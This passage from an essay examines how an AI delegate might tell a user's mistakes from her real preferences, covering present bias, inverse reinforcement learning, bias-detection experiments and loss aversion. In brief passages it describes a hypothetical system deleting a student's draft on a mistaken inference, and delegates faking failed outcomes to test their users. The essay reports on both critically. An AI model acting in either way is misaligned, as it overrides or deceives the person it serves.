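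The delegate can store the user's reason with any instruction that rests on a factual belief. If it stores only "buy the brand," it has nothing to check. If it also stores her reason, that the brand is stronger, it can tell her when that is false and ask whether she still wants the brand.

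## Whether error can be told from preference in a record of choices

Unless a delegate is meant only to reproduce its user's choices, it has to consider which of them are errors. It mostly has to work from a record of what she did, and quite different reasons can produce the same record.

Suppose a man who owes the user money offers her 100 euros now or 110 next month, and she takes the 100. She would, however, choose 110 euros in thirteen months over 100 in twelve. Present bias with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 1 predicts both choices. In the first, only the 110 is delayed, so she compares 100 with 0.8 × 110 = 88 and takes the 100. In the second, β reduces both payments, so she compares 80 with 88 and waits for the 110.

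A sensible belief about the man would lead to the same answers. Suppose she has no present bias but thinks that any payment he postpones has a 20% chance of never arriving. The 110 next month is then worth 88 on average, against 100 now. If he postpones both payments, both carry the risk, and she again compares 80 with 88. Because β and the chance of payment both multiply the postponed amounts, no number of further choices between dated payments from this man would show which explanation is correct.

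The delegate still needs to know which explanation is right. If she is present-biased, taking the 100 costs her 10 euros, and the choice may be worth correcting. If the man defaults one time in five, a delegate that waits on her behalf gets her an average of 88 euros instead of 100. Correcting her wrongly would therefore cost her 12 euros on average, slightly more than the 10 she would lose if the delegate failed to correct a real bias. She might also be wrong about how often he defaults, but then she needs to be told how reliably he pays, and a device that commits her to waiting would not correct her belief.

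The record rules out some explanations. Suppose she is steadily impatient and discounts every month of waiting by a tenth, so that δ is 0.9 and β is 1. She values 110 next month at 99, so she takes 100 now. With both payments a year further away, she would value the earlier one at 0.9¹² × 100, about 28.2, and the later one at 0.9¹³ × 110, about 28.0, so she would still take the earlier one. In her second answer she chose the later one, so steady impatience can't fully explain her choices.

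Present bias is not the only possible explanation for such a reversal. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that Richard Thaler's example also fits someone whose needs change over time. The user may be short of money this month and expect to be comfortable next year. Putting things off is just as ambiguous. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) considers a task whose difficulty varies from one period to the next, so a patient person may sensibly wait for an easy day. In one of its examples, someone with no present bias behaves almost identically to someone with a β of 0.7 who faces a different spread of difficulty.

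*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) suggests asking whether a person would rather commit now or stay free to decide later. A user who expects to be tempted has a reason to commit to the 110, while one who doubts the man will pay would rather wait to see whether he is still solvent. The test works well for a user who foresees her own temptation, but a present-biased user who expects to be patient next year will, like the doubter, see no need to commit.

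### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Computer scientists call the attempt to infer someone's goals from her behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little behaviour settles by itself. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all her biases. Together these produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation:

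p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows a person's behaviour, π, perfectly and only has to find the person's goals, R, and the planner, p, that turns goals into behaviour. They first prove that for any goals, some planner produces exactly this behaviour, since a planner can ignore the goals and always return π. The formula for error in Ludwig and colleagues has the same difficulty, because one observed choice has to determine both a considered choice and an error. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the observer then does for the person, the loss is at least half of the worst possible under some goals that fit the behaviour.

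When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of goals and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and by this measure three absurd pairs are among the simplest. In the first, the user wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In the second, she wants at every moment to do exactly what she is doing, which is revealed preference taken literally. In the third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and gets every decision wrong. The program for each pair needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. No pair that fits her behaviour can be much simpler than these, because any such pair must contain enough information to generate that behaviour.

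A sensible explanation of the user's choices also has an opposite that is about as simple and fits her behaviour equally well. The opposite explanation reverses all her goals and assumes that she pursues the reverse of whatever goals she has, so the two reversals cancel out. When she takes the 100 euros, she may want money, or she may want to avoid it and consistently act against her own goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are about as simple as any, but they only argue that the sensible pair is more complicated. It would have to include, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design an odd language in which the sensible pair was shortest.

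The theorem leaves open the possibility that people have real preferences and that others can discover them. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone can't supply them. They see "no reason for despair", and hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will be enough to discover people's preferences.

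Even asking the user requires an assumption of this kind. Her answers are also behaviour, so they are already part of π, and π is compatible with a planner under which she lies every time. Few people would object to assuming that someone who understands a question usually answers it honestly. It is much more contentious to assume that her patient plans express her real goals, and a company that builds that assumption into a delegate should tell her so.

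### Building the bias in, or learning it

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already tried putting specific biases into the model. Their program allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting is related to the β–δ formula, but it divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. The program calculates how probable each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs and biases is, given what a person did.

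In one example, a man walks through a grid of streets to find lunch three times. He ends up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, after a detour that kept him away from the donuts. A model without present bias infers that he prefers donuts. A model that includes present bias gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the cafe, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought he prefers the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

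The detour has other explanations. If there is a noodle shop along the way, he may have been heading for it without knowing it was closed. When people explained walks like these in their own words, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary tastes more often than temptation. Evans and colleagues could check their program only against human judgement, and they list finding a better standard as a priority. The program also treats the preference without discounting as the real one, which Bernheim disputes.

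Knowing the exact form of the bias may not be enough either. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even an observer with the right model of how hyperbolic discounters choose generally can't learn enough about their goals from their behaviour to identify the best policy for them. They also point out that "best" is ambiguous for someone who, like the user on payday, abandons her own plan.

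The other approach is to learn the bias from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the risk of a programmer assuming the wrong bias. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student forecast badly, but a system that assumes impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

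To get round the theorem, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also assume either that the observer already knows what the person wanted in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. They tested both versions on simulated people who moved around small grids collecting rewards. Some were present-biased, short-sighted or overconfident. The score was the share of the available reward that a good planner would collect by following the inferred goals. Treating everyone as optimal gave 67% on average, and allowing for random slips gave 80%. Learning the bias gave about 90% when the observer knew some of the goals, and 86% when it started by assuming near-optimal behaviour.

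They also ran the second version without that starting point, so that the program learned goals and bias together. For present-biased people who didn't foresee their own temptation, it predicted 71% of moves in new grids, compared with 62% for the version that began near optimal. But a planner that followed its inferred goals collected only 2.6% of the available reward, compared with 87.5% for the other version. The better predictor had learned almost nothing about what these people wanted. This is strong evidence against judging a delegate by its match rate alone, though it comes from a simulation. Nobody could calculate the reward score for a real user, because nobody has a list of her true goals.

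Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. The neural network they needed for learning a bias planned less accurately than an exact method, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Later work still relies on assumptions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on training language models from people's ratings, assumes that people have true preferences which bias can obscure. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning what suits her, and finds that an observer can in general infer only her favourite action in each situation, not how she ranks the rest.

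With the right assumptions, a bias can even make someone's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who could reach either of two rewards by passing a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that uncertainty can help too. Suppose the user has to decide which online sellers to trust. Her choices about doubtful sellers show whether she would rather risk being cheated or miss a bargain, while her choices about obviously honest or dishonest sellers don't. The paper proves that an observer can sometimes recover this trade-off exactly, even if the user doesn't decide optimally. But it assumes that her preferences consist of such a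 trade-off.

### Two users with the same record

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that something like the 100-against-110 problem arises for a user who learns from experience. She repeatedly chooses between options with fixed but unknown probabilities of success, such as delivery firms that sometimes bring her parcels on time. Each time, she draws a plausible success rate for every firm from her current beliefs and picks the firm with the highest rate, a rule called Thompson sampling. The observer sees which firm she picks, but not whether the parcel arrives on time.

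A biased user misperceives what happens. She registers a real success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. A firm with a true success rate of μ therefore seems to her to have a rate of

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

If u is 0.75 and v is 0.15, a firm that is on time 60% of the time seems to the biased user to be on time 51% of the time. An unbiased user could have firms that really are on time at the rates the biased user perceives. If both users start with the same beliefs, they have the same chance of picking any given firm, the same chance of registering a success with it, and so the same chance of holding any given set of beliefs in the next round. This is also true of every later round, so the observer can't do better than guessing which user is biased, however long the record. In simulations, standard classifiers, the best possible statistical rule and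 Qwen3-4B, a small language model, were all right about half the time.

This result depends heavily on the observer not seeing the true outcomes. In another simulation, an observer who saw them gradually worked out which user was biased. A delegate that tracks its user's parcels or reads her bank statements will often see outcomes too, and it could check how often the man in the first example pays his debts. The bias may also do little harm. As long as u is greater than v, it shrinks the perceived differences between firms but doesn't change their order, so the biased user should still settle on the best one eventually. The order reverses only if she is more likely to register a failure as a success than to register a real success as one.

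Biechy and colleagues then consider confirmation bias, in which the user is more likely to see an option's failure as a success the more she already trusts that option. This can do much more damage, because she may stay with a bad option forever. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, the biased user's loss relative to always choosing the best option was 17 times that of an unbiased user.

To detect this bias, the observer makes the option fail several times in a row, regardless of the true outcome. An unbiased user stops trusting the option and switches, while a biased user who trusts it enough explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user is confident enough in the option at the start, a finite run of failures can distinguish the two at any error rate the observer chooses. For one such user, their formula guarantees success after 260 rounds,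 but 16 were enough in simulation. When the user was free to switch, the test took 27 rounds. Qwen3-4B did less well with the records of such tests. Its confidence scores separated the two kinds of user fairly well, but its yes-or-no verdicts levelled off at about 68% correct.

The impossibility result is about a fixed misperception, whereas the successful test detects one that grows with confidence, so the two theorems together don't show that intervention can detect a bias that observation can't. If a user misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, she sees forced failures just as she would without the bias, and the test can't detect it. As Biechy and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone.

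### May a delegate test its user?

Few people would keep a delegate that made sixteen of their parcels late to see how they reacted. Biechy and colleagues agree that this is far too disruptive, and say that researchers should strictly prohibit made-up outcomes. They want tests to have the user's consent, low stakes and evidence that she can verify. They add that detecting a bias doesn't by itself make anyone better off, and that a user who sticks with her choice may be right. The test disrupts unbiased users too. Even in the gentler version, they had almost ten forced failures on average.

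A fake failure can also create the belief it is supposed to detect. If the delegate pretended that the man had missed a payment, the user would have good reason to distrust him, whatever she had thought before. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related problem with systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then treat the sales as evidence that people like the products.

The delegate could learn more by changing the real offer. Suppose it persuades the man to have a bank guarantee the 110 euros. If the user took the 100 because she distrusted him, she will now value the later payment at the full 110 and wait. If her β is 0.8, she will still value it at 88 and take the 100. This test involves no deception, and she gets a better offer whatever the result. It seems reasonable for a delegate to run such tests if she has agreed to them in general, even if it doesn't announce each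 one. A refusal to wait would still be ambiguous, because she might need the money this month.

### Evidence that settles more

Choices people make when they know the facts are especially useful for telling error from preference. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a strong hand, a choice that fits two opposite goals. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is even better than hers. They note that in practice people could tell which is true by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, although this too relies on ordinary assumptions about people.

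If the user has never made an informed choice between the painkillers, the delegate can look at what well-informed people buy, provided they want the same thing as the user. This is a fair assumption for headaches but a doubtful one for health plans, where people differ in how much they mind a large bill.

The user's reasons also help, particularly when the delegate can check them. "He never pays on time" is a claim about the man's payment record, while "I know I should wait" suggests temptation. But people's descriptions of themselves also change with their circumstances. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) analyses repeated surveys from before an Italian earthquake and finds that the patience people report changes with their income. A user who calls herself impatient at the end of an expensive month may mostly be reacting to a shortage of money.

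The delegate can also explain the possible mistake and see whether she changes her mind. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of relying on this because arguments can change people's judgements of what is rational, and even the order of questions can affect how they describe their own values. A change of mind is therefore better evidence of a mistake if it follows a plain statement of fact than if it follows an argument for patience.

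In the debt example, the delegate could first show her that the man has paid on time for five years. If she then decides to wait, distrust probably explained her earlier choices, and she needed only the information. If she still takes the 100 euros because her boiler has broken, she has a good reason to want the money now. If she takes it but says she would rather have arranged in advance to wait, present bias becomes a much more likely explanation than it was from her choices alone.

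## Which of their own biases people disown when shown them

If a user changes a choice after someone explains what may be wrong with it, her delegate has some reason to correct similar choices in future, and if she keeps it, some reason to leave them alone. Economists have tested whether people change their choices after such explanations, mostly with choices about risk. The evidence on the painkillers and the savings is less direct.

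### What pharmacists buy

*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) matched American households' purchases from 2004 to 2011 with a survey of what each household's main shopper knew about headache remedies. At the time of the study, the pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for a hundred Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for a hundred of its own, which had the same active ingredient and dose. The average household bought a national brand of headache remedy 26% of the time, but pharmacists did so only 9%.

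Pharmacists differ from other shoppers in many ways, so Bronnenberg and colleagues compared people who shopped in the same chain, area and quarter, and adjusted for income and other characteristics. Shoppers who could name all the active ingredients in the survey were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than shoppers who could name none. Among people who knew all the ingredients and thought store brands were just as safe, working as a pharmacist or doctor made little further difference. This suggests pharmacists buy store brands because of what they know.

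A delegate could therefore use pharmacists as its benchmark for painkillers, provided that its user wants the same thing from a painkiller as they do. Chefs could be the benchmark for salt, sugar and baking soda, where they choose the store brand for 77% of their purchases, compared with 60% for the average shopper. But across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef lowers the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. A delegate that replaced every national brand in the user's basket with a store brand would go well beyond what the experts do.

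The study compares different people, so it doesn't show that an ordinary shopper would switch if someone told her the facts. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment by Cox, Coney and Ruppe in which telling consumers that painkillers had similar active ingredients had no discernible effect on what they chose. They also point out that a pharmacist knows more facts and knows which of them matter. A user who reads that two pills contain the same ingredient may still suspect that the cheap one is less pure. If she keeps buying the brand after reading her delegate's note, the delegate should ask whether she thinks the generic is as safe and effective, because she may have another false belief that the note didn't correct.

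### Rules people want to follow, and then break

Leonard Savage reversed one of his choices in Allais's problem and said that he had corrected an error. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) defend his reasoning against the philosopher John Broome's critique of arguments that assume people can become rational by reasoning. Whether other people would also reverse their choice and call the original an error is an empirical question.

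*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports an experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first decided whether to let each of several rules choose for them, which in effect made each rule a very simple delegate. One rule was that if you choose lottery A from A, B and C, you should also choose A from just A and B. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so participants judged the rule without knowing the prizes. If the experimenters picked a rule for payment, participants who had accepted it received the result of the rule's choice, while those who had refused it made that choice themselves.

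People accepted the six standard rules about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, such as taking B once C is no longer available. People accepted the reversed rules only about 10% of the time.

Everyone then made 33 choices between lotteries that the experimenters had selected to get them to break the rules. People who had accepted a rule broke it in 30% of the relevant choices, and people who had refused it did so in 24%, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting a rule apparently didn't help people follow it. A delegate should therefore expect many users to break rules they say they accept.

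Finally, participants saw each of their conflicts on a single screen, with the rule beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts with a standard rule, dropped the rule in 13%, left everything as it was in 37%, and made some other change in 3%. With the reversed rules, they changed their choices in 20% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 35%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards, though they warn against generalising from one experiment.

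That warning was sensible. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, found that most papers citing the experiment use it as evidence that such violations are mistakes or that people will correct them. They reanalysed the data one rule at a time, allowing for each person having given many answers. People revised towards the standard rule more than towards its reverse for only two of the six rules, the one about removing lottery C and transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C).

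Independence, the rule that Allais's problem challenges, was not among them. Under this rule, if you prefer A to B, you should still prefer A when both are mixed with the same chance of something else. Nielsen and Rehbeck had tested independence separately on 500 people online. Participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 31% of the cases where the two conflicted, and to fit its reverse in 31% as well.

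Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on the rule about removing an option, with 451 Americans. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its reverse. This difference is in the expected direction and unlikely to be chance, but much smaller than the one found in the original laboratory. Also, 51% of participants accepted the reversed rule, which suggests that many were not reading closely.

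### Why someone might leave a choice alone

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found less support for independence in 1974. They gave people arguments against the choices they had made in Allais's problem and let them choose again, but violations of independence persisted. The sample had only 29 people and no real money was at stake, but Bayle and colleagues cite two recent, larger experiments with the same result.

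They offer two explanations for such persistence. One is that people understand independence and reject it, perhaps because they value certainty in a way that violates it. The other is that the rule is hard to apply to complicated lotteries, so people don't see that they have broken it. A delegate should respect a user who rejects the rule, but a user who can't see how it applies may still be making a mistake that she would want corrected.

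For at least one rule, difficulty is the more likely reason people left conflicts unresolved. Under the dominance rule, you should take a lottery if it always gives you a better chance of winning more than any given amount. There is little good reason to break this rule, and 90% of participants in the Ohio laboratory accepted it, more than accepted any other rule. Yet 85% of those who accepted it broke it at least once, and they left 49% of the conflicts unresolved, presumably because they had missed the point or lost patience. In a version where people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, they left 33% of the first conflicts for a given rule unresolved, but 65% of the last ones. A delegate therefore shouldn't assume that a user who leaves a choice unchanged after many such questions has considered it carefully.

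It is more plausible that people reject independence itself. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online participants a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check an answer that seems obvious. Below-average scorers changed their lotteries to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Above-average scorers changed their lotteries in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. If careful thought led people to accept the rule, the more reflective group should have favoured it more. The result is only a correlation, but it weakens the argument that a delegate should enforce independence because its user would accept the rule after careful thought.

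Mongin (2019) thinks economists should collect people's reflective judgements as well as their choices, and pay special attention to people whose judgements show them to be rational. When these people endorse a rule, he argues, they give it a different kind of support than choices alone do. A puzzle score is a crude way to identify them, but the split in the online experiment suggests that it matters whose revisions one counts.

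### Smaller steps

People may accept a principle when it is broken into steps, even if they can't see it all at once. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) broke the independence axiom into six simpler rules and tested them on 596 Cornell students, 237 of whom returned for a second session two to four weeks later. The students made hypothetical investments that determined how much they could spend each year after age 65. They faced the same choice in several forms, such as a gamble shown in two stages and the same gamble shown only as the overall probability of each result. Among the students who attended both sessions, 26.1% initially chose differently between these two forms.

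The experimenters then put the conflicting choices side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose the same option in both. Students could change one choice, both or neither. Among those who attended both sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%. Circular choices, which break transitivity, fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%.

By the end, the random variation in the students' choices had fallen by an estimated 70%. Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in average risk aversion, although their estimate of the average is imprecise. This supports Thoma's objection to preference purification, which removes a person's caution along with her biases. A delegate could help its user choose consistently while leaving her about as cautious as before.

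These results fit the idea that independence is hard to follow as a whole. But someone can agree to each small step and still dislike where the steps lead. The students were also choosing among imaginary pensions, and the experiment didn't include reversed rules, so we can't tell how readily they would have agreed to a silly rule.

### The same plan at two prices

Some framing effects come from poor arithmetic. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi that offered people either $24 in 15 days or $10 invested for 15 days at 6% a day, compounded daily. The two are worth almost exactly the same, so anyone who pays more for one has probably miscalculated. But the delegate's user knows that 30 euros a month is 360 a year, and still prefers a different health plan depending on whether the price is given per month or per year.

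In *Consent's Been Framed*, Chwang discusses a patient who agrees to an operation with a 90% chance of survival but would refuse one with a 10% chance of death. He considers the objection that the word "survival" might change what the patient values, so that neither answer is a mistake. He replies that it is irrational for a person's values to change just because she read a different word. He concludes that a framing effect can invalidate consent to medical treatment in the same way as ignorance of the risks, but that buying a bicycle needs no such scrutiny. By this standard, a delegate shouldn't treat the user's reaction to one way of presenting the price as her decision about health insurance, though it could rely on that reaction when buying her a toaster.

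Chwang's reply shows that something has gone wrong when the same person gives both answers, but it doesn't show which answer she should keep, and there may be no such answer. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein argue in *Making Better Decisions* that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In one of their examples, people would pay $10 on average to get rid of a migraine, but $3.20 if they first compared the price with $1.90, and $17.80 if they first compared it with $19.

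The same thing happens with serious decisions. Johnson and colleagues report a study of 63 men aged 55 to 75 who valued health states related to prostate cancer by two standard methods. The two methods led to different recommended treatments for between 21% and 52% of the men, depending on the severity of the cancer. Only two men ranked the health states the same way under both methods. In another study, 60 physicians valued heart disease states by two methods, and the recommended treatment changed for 60% of them, so medical training doesn't seem to remove the problem.

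Showing the user both prices for the health plans may likewise lead her to form a new preference. That is still useful, because she has to choose a plan, but the delegate shouldn't use her answer to overrule the choices she made last year in other areas of her life.

People who keep a more expensive drug plan may have reasons unrelated to price. Benjamin and colleagues describe interviews in which Zhang and Abaluck helped older Americans use an official website to find the cheapest drug plan that covered them. Few wanted to switch. Some said a relative had chosen their plan, while others were satisfied enough and feared that a new plan might have a hidden drawback. A delegate that switched these people to the cheapest plan would treat inertia, trust in a relative and reasonable suspicion as the same mistake.

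### Does a loss hurt as much as people expect?

The user who buys the warranty weighs a possible 200-euro repair bill as though it were 450 euros. She may be predicting how the bill will feel. Deborah Kermer and other psychologists argued in 2006 that people often overestimate how much a loss will hurt.

Suppose the bill would actually feel like a loss of 250 euros. With a 5% chance of a breakdown, avoiding the risk is worth 12.50 euros to her, but the warranty costs 20. She would be buying it because she overestimates how bad the loss would feel, so the delegate has much the same reason to decline the warranty as to buy the generic painkiller. If the bill would feel like a loss of 450 euros, avoiding the risk is worth 22.50, and buying the warranty is not a mistake. A delegate therefore can't decide whether to correct loss aversion without knowing something about how losses feel to its user.

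When an uninsured appliance breaks, the delegate could ask the user how bad the bill was and compare her answer with what she had predicted. But her answer would cover only the bill, not any earlier worry that a warranty would have spared her. A user who had worried about the washing machine for two years might be quite calm when it broke.

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin treat feelings of loss as real but dependent on what a person expected. Paying for the warranty might therefore not feel like a loss, because once she has decided to buy it, she expects to pay the 20 euros. Without it, she expects a 95% chance of no bill and a 5% chance of a large one, and she compares whatever happens with both possibilities.

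In a simple version of their model, she cares equally about the money and about these comparisons. Going without the warranty costs her 10 euros on average. The chance that a bill arrives is 0.05, and she then feels a loss of 200 euros relative to the 95% prospect of no bill, which contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 200 = 9.5. If no bill arrives, her relief relative to the 5% prospect of one also contributes 9.5. With λ at 2.25, the loss outweighs the relief by

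(2.25 − 1) × 9.5 ≈ 11.9.

The total cost of going without the warranty is therefore about 21.9 euros, so she should buy it. If λ is 1.955, the average Brown and colleagues found, the total is about 19.1 euros, so she should decline it.

If feelings of loss depend on expectations, someone else can influence those feelings. Johnson and colleagues describe how New Jersey and Pennsylvania let drivers choose between cheaper car insurance with a limited right to sue and more expensive insurance with a full one. The cheaper policy was the default in New Jersey, where 79% preferred it, while the more expensive one was the default in Pennsylvania, where 70% preferred it. When researchers assigned the default themselves, 53% of people chose the full right to sue if it was their default, compared with 23% if it wasn't.

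Johnson and colleagues give loss aversion, the effort of switching, and the tendency to read a default as advice as possible reasons. If loss aversion is the reason and the feelings are real, drivers in both states may have chosen well, because each group would have minded giving up what it had. But by the same reasoning, a shop could give the user a reason to buy a warranty by ticking the box in advance, which is hard to accept. The delegate can avoid much of this problem by deciding whether to insure an appliance before it looks at the shop's offer.

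There is very little evidence on whether people stand by their loss aversion on reflection. The closest comes from a study by Benjamin and colleagues, in which students moved towards every rule except one, that outcomes which are no longer possible shouldn't affect a choice. The students imagined being 50 and chose between a safe investment and a risky one. One screen showed only this choice, while another also showed, greyed out, what could have happened if their earlier investments had gone differently. Some students chose differently on the two screens, and these inconsistencies didn't decline even after several chances to reconsider.

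So some people may think it reasonable to compare their position with what might have been. But the result concerns imaginary pensions, not repair bills, and Benjamin and colleagues say that loss aversion shows up mainly in small-stakes choices. The result is a reason for a delegate to be cautious about removing loss aversion by default, but it is far from showing that people would defend the warranty.

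### Wishing to have saved

Evidence that people disown their present bias usually comes from regret. In a 2023 survey by Börsch-Supan and others, cited by Ludwig and colleagues, half or more of a representative sample of older Americans wished they had saved more, so this regret is common in that group. A delegate that ignored it would be hard to defend.

But regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake, as Bernheim argues. Some of these people may have planned sensibly but had bad luck, and others may have made a factual error about how much their state pension would pay. If so, only some of the regret in the survey is evidence against spending on payday.

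A better test requires people to give something up. When people choose commitments, such as a savings account they can't open for a year, economists have taken this as a sign that they want protection from their own impatience. Étienne Brown reports that 78% of participants set binding limits on their screen time, which looks like strong evidence of this kind.

But people also accept commitments for reasons other than wanting to correct a bias. In an experiment on gym attendance that Mariana Carrera and others published in 2022, some people accepted both a commitment to go more often and a commitment to go less often. Someone who skips the gym when she is tired can benefit from the first, but the second can only get in her way. People who accepted both may have misunderstood the offers, taken them as advice or wanted to be agreeable. Some of those who accepted only the commitment to go more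 often presumably did so for the same reasons, but no one could tell that from their choice. Similarly, a large share of workers joined Save More Tomorrow, but some of them may have joined for reasons like these.

Refusing a commitment is just as hard to interpret, because the users who most underestimate their own bias see the least reason to commit. In the payday example, the user's β is 0.7. If she believes it is 0.9, she expects to value the 12 units from saving at 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 when payday comes, more than the 10 from spending. She therefore sees no need to commit, and on payday she spends the money.

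Even someone who knows her β exactly may refuse. Suppose there is a chance q that her boiler breaks before payday, in which case spending the money would give her 20 units instead of 10. Without a commitment, she will spend the money in either case and receive 10 + 10q units on average. With a strict commitment, she always saves and gets 12. The commitment is worth having only if

12 > 10 + 10q,

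so she should refuse it whenever the chance of a breakdown is above one in five. Her refusal wouldn't mean that she approves of spending her savings on an ordinary payday.

A delegate can learn more from what its user does after living with a commitment. By the time a three-month savings instruction lapses, she has had less to spend after three paydays. Renewing it then is better evidence that she wants it than signing up was, especially if renewal takes some effort and her delegate doesn't remind her how well she has done.

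### Changing an answer to please

People who change their minds in an experiment may be doing what they think the experimenter wants. Telling them on a screen that two of their choices are inconsistent suggests that something needs fixing, even if the screen also says there are no right answers. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have tested whether people break rules by mistake or on purpose, and that both main approaches involve some "education" or "preaching".

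Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure this pressure by also showing students pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students revised only 1.9% of these pairs, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones. This rules out a general habit of changing answers whenever they can. It is weaker evidence against a wish to please, because students who thought the experimenters valued consistency would also have left the consistent pairs alone.

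Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed rules are a better check, because anyone who revises out of obedience should do so for a silly rule as well as a sensible one. When laboratory participants resolved a conflict by changing either their choices or the rule, they kept the rule and changed their choices 79% of the time for standard rules and 36% of the time for reversed ones. The 36% is a rough measure of how often people go along with a rule because they accepted it earlier, so only revisions beyond it count in favour of the standard rules. Online, there were no such additional revisions for the independence rule.

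A user may agree with her delegate to please it, or because she assumes it knows best. To allow for this, the delegate could describe both ways of resolving a conflict at equal length and vary which one comes first. If she is choosing a health plan, it could sometimes start with the case for wider cover and sometimes with the case for the basic plan. If she usually agrees with whichever case she reads first, the delegate has learned very little about which plan she wants.

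## What changes when one delegate makes many small choices

A user may think hard about her health plan once a year, but hardly anyone does that for every warranty, refundable ticket and delivery slot. She reacts to these small risks one at a time, while her delegate has one policy for all of them and may apply it thousands of times. A reaction that seems reasonable for a single risk can become expensive when the delegate repeats it that often.

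### Samuelson's bet

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague at MIT a bet on a coin toss, in which he would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Loss aversion can explain both answers. If he weights losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains, one bet is worth

½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25,

so he refuses it. If he considers two bets together, he has a one in four chance of gaining 400, an even chance of gaining 100, and a one in four chance of losing 200. The pair is worth

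¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = 25,

so he accepts. When he wins one bet and loses the other, he sees only a gain of 100, and the loss never gets its extra weight.

Over a hundred bets, the expected gain is $5,000. He loses money overall only if he wins 33 or fewer, and the chance of that is about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,300. A delegate that had learned from his refusals of single bets would refuse all hundred, one after another. It could have a perfect match rate and still cost him thousands of dollars that he was almost certain to win. (The example needs a loss weight above 2. At the average of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found, he would just about accept a single bet.)

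Few people are offered bets like Samuelson's, but Stefánsson points out in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that declining a warranty is a bet of the same kind. He guesses that most people would decline the warranty if they were buying a hundred laptops for a firm, even if they would buy it for one laptop of their own.

### Which answer should give way?

Samuelson proved that his colleague's two answers conflict with expected utility theory, provided the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had won or lost on the others. Suppose the colleague has already played 99 bets. Whatever their result, he doesn't want another, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. The same reasoning makes 98 better than 99, and so on down to none. He could resolve the conflict either by accepting single bets or by turning down the hundred.

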